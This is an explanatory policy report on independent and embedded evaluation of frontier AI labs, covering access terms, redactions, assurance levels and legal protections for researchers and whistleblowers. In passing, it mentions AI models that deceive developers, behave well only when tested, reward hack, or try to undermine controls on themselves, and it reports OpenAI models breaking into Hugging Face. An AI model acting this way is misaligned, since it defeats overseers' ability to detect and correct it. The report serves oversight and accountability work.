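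Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in September 2026 that such tests come too late. By the time testers receive a finished model, the lab's own staff may already be using it. If something in its training rewarded deception, the testers see only the resulting model, which may also have learned to behave well in tests.

METR had already tried a partial remedy in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model, which dealt with some of the timing problem. But the companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

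### Promises and conditions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further, promising "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators in an essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI was under some pressure at the time because details had recently emerged of how its models had broken into Hugging Face, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

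A promise of access leaves a lot open. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing of AI, published an open letter with more specific demands. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who all signed in a personal capacity. It sets five conditions:

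1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No lab owns them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each lab admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the lab.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the lab's board directly. The lab can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
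4. The lab cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the lab's own senior staff who assess risk, including private conversations with employees.

Several signatories run or work for organisations that do this kind of testing, such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio. So they have an interest in labs admitting evaluators, but they know better than most people what obstacles evaluators face. AI Evaluator Forum also points to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, which METR used for its risk report.

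OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defined a safety claim as a specific statement that evidence can test, and wanted each claim to name the risks, conditions and assumptions it covers. The invented claim about Heron would qualify. OpenAI invited assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether its teams had followed the conditions in them. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

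Giving a lab time to make repairs before publication makes sense when testers find a flaw that someone could exploit, and it follows the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. It makes less sense when testers find that the lab broke its own rules, because publishing that would not help an attacker, and a delay would mainly protect the lab.

Meanwhile, the labs and the evaluators were negotiating in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In public, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

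The labs feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. According to one of the people, the two sides had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who has read one lab's training methods would be valuable to the others. But a third person told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect is often the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a training method that makes a model more capable may also make it more deceptive, and an evaluator who found this would struggle to explain it without describing the method.

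### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after that story appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show this material to evaluators, who would publish their own evidence and conclusions.

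The terms are fairly close to the pledge. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

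METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. That right discourages unjustified redactions, because Anthropic can't hide METR's objection.

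The strongest doubts concern METR. Gyges argued in September, before the terms were public, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too small, too close to the people it would check, and dependent on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside from an audit.

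That comparison seems partly fair, but few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them know each other. METR's record also counts in its favor, because it has published findings that were unflattering to the labs. It told the public that no single time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was reliable, and NPR reports that a later report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cited, have legal authority, while METR needs the labs' permission.

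### What OpenAI's evaluators agreed to

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on what each assessment needed, it offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. The agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research are the easiest to examine because both organisations published many of their terms.

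Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI runs after training to detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer and broader project. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will look at training, testing and how OpenAI uses the models internally.

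Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It acknowledges that this does not amount to "employee-like" access.

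**Pay and staff.** Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and lends equipment and desks. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them its most valuable secrets, but the same power would let OpenAI turn away its most persistent critic and cite security as the reason.

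**Conversations with employees.** Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo over lunch that a team skipped a safety test before giving colleagues a new model. It makes sense to seek confirmation, because the engineer may be mistaken or unaware that another team ran the test. A formal statement from OpenAI would also be stronger evidence than the engineer's remark, and OpenAI would be accountable if the statement proved false. But there may be no record of a test that nobody ran, and asking OpenAI to confirm the story might reveal the source.

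OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything substantive. Some employees may well keep quiet, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, concerned contact with METR.

**Redaction.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover a great deal, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI can make similar requests of Apollo, even for the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions.

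**Internal models.** Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for its own use. In a hypothetical case, evaluators find that Heron's released version deceives its users in one task out of 1,000, while an unreleased successor does so in 20 out of 1,000. Under such a rule, the public report could contain only the first figure. Readers would think the lab had the problem under control while it was getting worse.

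The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings, so someone besides OpenAI's managers will see both figures. The committee may be better placed than the public to act on them, but outsiders will have no way of knowing what it read or how it responded.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and if that isn't enough, to the committee directly. This protects Transluce because no manager can keep a complaint from the board, but Transluce is still appealing to one part of OpenAI against another.

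The other two agreements are narrower or less independent. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help improve their work, and will publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it will do less to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

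### Measured against the five conditions

| Condition | OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Partly met: Transluce takes no pay and writes its own report, but OpenAI approves its staff | Partly met: Anthropic has no veto, but some METR staff have close ties to lab employees |
| Several organisations | Met on numbers: OpenAI has admitted four | Met on numbers: Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
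| Openness | Partly met: evaluators can describe their limits, but OpenAI can request broad redactions and Transluce can't publish results on internal models | Largely met: redactions fall into narrow categories and METR can criticise them |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak: OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access | Weak: METR depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw |
| Employee-level access | Not met, as Transluce acknowledges | Largely met |

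Taken together, the two labs are furthest from meeting the fourth condition. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and the two sides have not agreed on the details. That gives Transluce a reason to be tactful. It may well resist doing so, and its promise to publish OpenAI's refusals will make any pressure easier to see. A contract that guaranteed the second visit, whatever Transluce found on the first, would remove that reason.

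OpenAI tells its critics that embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed standards. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet approved, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the evaluators have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

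Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. People often discuss a problem with colleagues long before anyone writes a report about it, so an evaluator who can't read those discussions may not know what to ask for.

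Apollo itself said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The same article reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

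An evaluator's chance of finding a problem depends on how many training runs it examines and who chooses them. Suppose a lab has carried out ten runs and two of them rewarded deception. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 20 per cent chance of picking one of those two. With three runs, the chance rises to 53 per cent. If the lab chooses the run and already suspects which ones rewarded deception, the chance could be zero. OpenAI has a good reason for pointing METR to its largest run, because new problems are probably most likely to appear there, but a clean result would be little evidence about the other runs.

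Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. He seems right about the shortfall. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce's planned return in 2027 will be a fair test of whether OpenAI meant these terms as a first step toward that pledge or as a substitute for it.

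### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's other large agreement raises the problem of payment more sharply. On 18 September, the same day as the open letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would embed evaluators to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

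Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits if they keep trusting the technology. Whether the agreement meets the Forum's first condition depends on what counts as "other significant commercial business", but a joint programme of this size comes at least uncomfortably close to qualifying.

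Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in the same announcement and said that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them, suggests that Anthropic is right. Labs could start without waiting for a government. Each could pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund's managers could assign evaluators to labs, so that no lab could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

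Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, avoids the problem for a six-week pilot but is much harder to sustain over years. An evaluator has to pay people whom the labs would also like to hire. Donors can cover the salaries, but a non-profit that depends on a few donors has to consider their views as well.

### Deadlines and a law

The White House accord gave the labs' promises some official backing. Six companies signed it in September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In December they agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim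 to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

For Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the December deadline at least turns a general promise into something outsiders can check. The Forum's letter had welcomed public support for embedded evaluators from chief executives including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor without giving anyone employee-level access. Stan also notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, limit the auditor to reviewing its published documents and truthfully announce that it had kept its word.

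Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty when an audit becomes inconvenient, as it can a voluntary pledge, and every large developer bears the same cost.

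Annual audits fit this industry awkwardly, though, because labs replace their models so often that an audit completed in January might describe a model that is off the market by June. Auditors could instead examine how a company tests and monitors all its models, since those practices change more slowly than the models. They would then learn less about any one model, so each would still need testing before release.

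### Four levels of assurance

People use the phrase "independent evaluation" both for a few days of testing under a strict contract and for a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers could tell such evaluations apart. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At Levels 2 and 3, auditors see progressively more and take less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should still work if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

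A reader of a level 1 audit could conclude that competent people had found nothing alarming in one system in the time they had, if the lab had been honest with them. At level 2, the reader could begin to trust that the auditors had checked the lab's statements against its records. At level 3, a lab would struggle to hide a serious problem from the auditors. A level 4 finding would be good enough for people who don't trust the lab at all, such as a rival government that had signed an AI treaty.

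METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol fit level 1. OpenAI's November agreements seem slightly above it, since the evaluators can see training records and internal models, but only those OpenAI chooses. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to level 2. Nothing either lab has signed comes near level 4, because the lab still owns the computers and keeps the records that the evaluators would have to check.

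The levels measure how well an audit could detect a problem, but a high level does not guarantee that the auditors will find it. The laboratories that certified Infineon's security chips had the source code and still missed two serious flaws. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

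If six people each read one record a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would get through only 720,000 records a year, about 0.15 per cent of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for incidents. A random sample of that size would be enough to detect common misbehaviour, but it would almost certainly miss a handful of break-ins, so METR would need automated searches to find those. If it used Anthropic's own search tools, it might miss the same incidents Anthropic had missed.

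Repeating a test is harder inside a lab than outside it. Anyone could buy another memory module and check what Frigo and colleagues had found, but checking what METR finds in Anthropic's records requires an invitation. A second team of evaluators could check METR's findings if the lab gave both teams the same material and kept their work separate until they had finished. OpenAI now has four organisations working on its models, but it has given them largely different tasks, so they are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes.

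## Legal protection for researchers and employees

Most of the people who found the hardware failures had not been invited to look by the manufacturer. They include VUSec, Midnight Blue, and the researchers who found the two flaws in Infineon's chips that certification laboratories had missed.

An AI lab may sue people who test its claims without an invitation, or close their accounts, and an employee who helps them may lose their job. The law therefore partly determines how much outsiders can check.

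### Two courts, two answers

Judges in the Netherlands and England have each ruled on whether a company could stop academics from publishing weaknesses in a secret protection. Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia worked on the research in both cases. They were free to publish after the Dutch ruling but had to wait two years after the English one.

In the Dutch case, NXP asked a court in Arnhem in 2008 to stop Radboud University researchers from publishing a paper on the cipher used in the MIFARE Classic card. The paper was due out that October. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, NXP argued that the paper would help criminals break into buildings and travel without paying, and would do considerable damage to NXP and to users worldwide.

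On 18 July, the court denied NXP an injunction, holding that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 allows some restrictions, so the judge had to weigh NXP's interests against the public's. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) quotes the court as saying that scientific publication "carries a lot of weight in a democratic society". The court also disagreed with NXP about the cause of any damage to the company, attributing it to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings" (The Next Web, 2008).

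NXP's main complaint was that it had too little time. *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (Dutch News, 2008) reports that Fred Rausch, a director, regretted that the article would appear before the company could take extra security measures, and said NXP had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning. The worry was reasonable, but a few more months would hardly have helped, since many systems kept the old cipher for years, and widespread fraud never followed on the Dutch travel system.

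Five years after the Arnhem ruling, Garcia, Verdult and Barış Ege had written a paper on Megamos Crypto, the secret cipher in a widely used car immobiliser. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless a chip in the key proves the key is genuine. They had informed the chip's maker of their findings about nine months before they were due to present the paper in August 2013. Volkswagen, which used the chip in many of its cars, asked the High Court in London to stop them. In June, Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order until a full trial. The paper would have disclosed the algorithm itself, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*.

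Article 10 applied in London as well. English law makes it hard to get an order against publication before a trial, because the company has to show that it would probably win. Birss thought Volkswagen would, mainly because the researchers had taken the cipher from software that a third party sold online. The judge thought it likely that the cipher had reached that software through somebody's breach of confidence. He accepted that the researchers could lawfully have worked out the cipher by examining a chip they had bought, but he thought they should have realised that the software's origins were doubtful.

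The judge also weighed the value of academic free speech against the security of millions of cars, which criminal gangs might steal with the paper's help. Volkswagen was willing to let the researchers publish without the most sensitive details, but they refused because they thought the paper needed those details.

The case never went to a full trial. The researchers negotiated with Volkswagen and published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay gave car makers two more years to choose a better immobiliser for new models. It did much less for cars already on the road, because their owners couldn't replace the chip and didn't know they had a reason to. The software the researchers took the cipher from had been on sale since 2009, so a well-organised gang could have done the same work. If removing one sentence was enough in 2015, a two-year ban on the whole paper looks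 excessive, though the researchers might have avoided it by compromising earlier.

The rulings are less contradictory than their outcomes suggest, because the Arnhem court considered researchers who had studied a card anyone could buy, while Birss considered information that might have been stolen. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account and reports the results is in much the same position as the Radboud team. A tester who relied on a leaked internal document would be closer to the Megamos researchers and could expect less sympathy, at least from an English judge.

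The largest AI labs are American, however, and a third case involving the same chip arose in the United States. In August 2008, three weeks after the Arnhem ruling, a federal judge in Boston temporarily barred three students from giving a conference talk about the city's transit cards, some of which used the MIFARE Classic chip. The transit authority had relied on the federal computer-crime law, but another judge lifted the order ten days later because that law probably didn't cover a talk to an audience. By then the conference was over, and all the attendees already had the slides.

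### American law on hacking and circumvention

The law in the Boston case was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000. The law hardly matters to someone who tests a memory module at home on their own computer, but it can matter to someone who tests an AI model, because they usually do so on the lab's computers.

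The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who types a request into a chatbot that the lab's terms of service prohibit therefore probably commits no federal crime. This is less certain for someone who opens a new account after the lab has closed their first, or whose requests make a model reveal somebody else's files.

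In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

The policy helps, but it binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. A lab can still sue, and states can prosecute under their own computer-crime laws. The policy's wording also fits AI awkwardly. A chatbot that leaks another customer's data plainly has a security flaw, but if it gives dangerous medical advice or helps to plan a fraud, a researcher might have to argue that this counts as a security flaw too.

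Copyright law adds a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption protects good-faith security research on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner has given permission. It would suit a researcher who had bought a memory module or a travel card. But researchers can't buy the servers that run a lab's model, so they would need the owner's permission for the exemption to apply.

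In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the request. The Register accepted that such research mattered but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed the advice. The difficulties researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as their ability to close accounts. An exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't remove those difficulties, because the section didn't cause them.

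The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027, and the next round of exemptions must be settled by then. Anyone seeking an AI exemption in that round needs examples of research that the circumvention ban itself prevented. Such examples may be scarce, because testing a chatbot only by typing requests may not legally count as circumvention.

The Register's reasoning is sound and shows a gap in US law. Criminal law may not punish a researcher, and copyright law may barely apply to them, but neither requires a lab to keep a critic as a customer.

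### Safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that the major AI developers publicly promise to protect safety researchers from lawsuits and account closures. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They argued that the terms and enforcement methods companies use against misuse also discourage honest safety tests. Reid Southen, a film illustrator and co-author of the paper, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of scenes from well-known films, and the company banned his account. He opened others to continue, and it banned those too.

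The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who do safety research in the public interest. To be protected, researchers would have to act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, but they would not need a university post. A rule limited to academics would have excluded Southen and small firms like Midnight Blue.

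The technical part protects researchers' accounts. A lab could let an independent body, such as a university or a public research programme, decide which researchers get access, or it could promise a proper appeal to anyone whose account it closes during good-faith work. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone other than the lab to have a say in these decisions, because a lab that judged every case alone could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

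*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up paper by many of the same people, dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It recommended a standard report form, rules of conduct for the people who use it, and company disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour. It also called for a central body to pass reports on to every company whose model might share the flaw.

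Suppose a lab claims that Heron 3.1 writes a usable phishing email in fewer than 5 per cent of two-hour trials, and a researcher tests this. After 60 trials she has nine successes, or 15 per cent, and the lab closes her account for attempted fraud. Without a safe harbour, she could publish her results, but the lab could reply that 60 trials were too few, and she could not run more. With a safe harbour, she would send the lab her records, an outside reviewer would confirm that she had kept the emails to herself, and the lab would have to reopen her account. She would then wait for an agreed period before publishing so that the lab could repair the safeguard.

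This kind of promise is weaker than a law, because the company that makes it can usually withdraw it for future research. It also doesn't bind anyone else, so if a lab's model runs inside another company's product, that other company could still sue or ban the researcher.

### Bug bounties and access programmes

Labs already invite outsiders to look for some kinds of flaws. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report flaws and usually promises not to sue those who follow its rules. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 for ordinary security flaws, such as leaks of customer data, but excluded attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

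OpenAI and Anthropic later ran bounties for that kind of attempt, each offering up to $25,000 in 2025 for a general way past a model's safeguards against helping with dangerous weapons. These were real adaptive tests by people outside the companies. But the labs selected the participants, and OpenAI required them to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their requests, the model's answers and everything the participants found. Keeping the attacks themselves secret is sensible when the subject is biological weapons, but the agreement went much further and stopped participants from publishing even a count of failed and successful attempts.

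Researcher-access programmes give approved applicants free or cheaper use of a model, but they do not necessarily change the terms of use. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, forbade users from bypassing its safety measures, and the company expected people with research credits to follow its ordinary usage rules.

| Route | Who gets in | What they can publish | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
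| Ordinary account | Almost anyone | Whatever they find | None if the terms forbid the test |
| OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty | People OpenAI selected | Nothing that the confidentiality agreement covered | Permission for tests within the rules |
| Researcher credits | Applicants the lab approves | Generally their own results | Usual terms still apply |
| Proposed safe harbour | Anyone who follows the rules | Their findings, after telling the lab | No lawsuit, and an outside appeal against a ban |

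A bounty helps the lab find flaws before criminals do, which doesn't depend much on the public hearing about them. The safe harbour is for readers who want to check a safety claim, and they need the counts. A lab could serve both purposes by letting participants publish the counts and keeping only the successful requests confidential.

### Criminals who pose as researchers

One objection to legally protecting researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers too, which is easier now that a model can write a convincing research plan.

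In an invented example, Heron's lab closes the accounts of 20 honest researchers and many more criminals in one month. All 20 researchers and 80 of the criminals appeal. If the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the honest appeals and 10 per cent of the dishonest ones, 18 researchers and eight criminals get their accounts back. Nearly a third of the reopened accounts would belong to criminals, even though the reviewer was right nine times out of ten.

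How much this matters depends on what the account allows. The eight criminals regain access to a public product with all its safeguards switched on. The appeal lets 18 studies continue and gives the criminals little, since they could probably have got the same access by opening a new account with another email address. The lab also knows who they are and can watch their accounts more closely.

The legal half of a safe harbour is harder to abuse because it applies only after someone has acted, when there is evidence of what they did with the results. A person who used emails Heron wrote to rob a pensioner could not credibly claim to have been testing it in the public interest, and the promise would not stop the police from prosecuting.

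The objection is much stronger where the access itself is dangerous. Winning an appeal shouldn't get anyone a model without its biological safeguards. Labs have good reason to check people's identity and plans before granting that kind of access, as Anthropic does when organisations apply for Mythos. A safe harbour for ordinary accounts can't replace this screening, but labs can have both.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

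Employees are often the only people who know that a lab has skipped a test or misdescribed its result. Their contact with outside evaluators became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang was a programme manager. The dismissals became public on 1 October, and a week later the three published a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter and the reason each of them said OpenAI had given for the dismissal.

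Korbak reported being told in conversation, never in writing, that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR". OpenAI gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, took this as a suggestion of having leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied doing so. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had read an executive's email. She answered that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do.

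OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was at least part of the complaint, although Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

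Some reporting partly supports the company's version. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard such information, since it would help someone break in. But OpenAI has published no evidence, METR declined to comment, and the three have no evidence beyond their own accounts of what they were told, so outsiders cannot yet tell which version is right.

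In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also worried that colleagues would now be afraid to speak, and that concern applies regardless of who is right. An employee who hears that someone lost a job over contact with METR, but not what that person did wrong, can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to say nothing.

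OpenAI could reduce that fear with little effort by telling employees in writing what they may share with each evaluator, and by giving anyone it dismisses over such contact a written reason that the person is free to publish. If the three did break clear rules, written reasons would also have strengthened OpenAI's case.

### Who may blow the whistle

The law would probably not have protected conversations with METR. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect the latter, and withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were justified.

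California's SB 53, as passed by the Legislature in 2025, bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers and from using a contract to prevent the report. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53 protects employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees need reasonable grounds for what they report, but they don't have to be correct.

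*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reasonably criticises the first threshold as too high, since an employee who expected a model to injure ten people would not reach it. But the paper describes SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above that threshold, which overlooks the second ground. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a test it had promised could be protected even if nobody was in danger. This second ground may well be more useful for checking safety claims.

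The procedure also favours employees more than an ordinary lawsuit would. If a lab dismisses a tester who has reported a skipped test to the attorney general, the tester need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report.

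The weak point in the California AI law's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a safeguard is switched off may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights. Winshell's word "illusion" seems too harsh, since the people the law covers are the most likely to know whether a lab's tests support its claims. Other employees also keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law.

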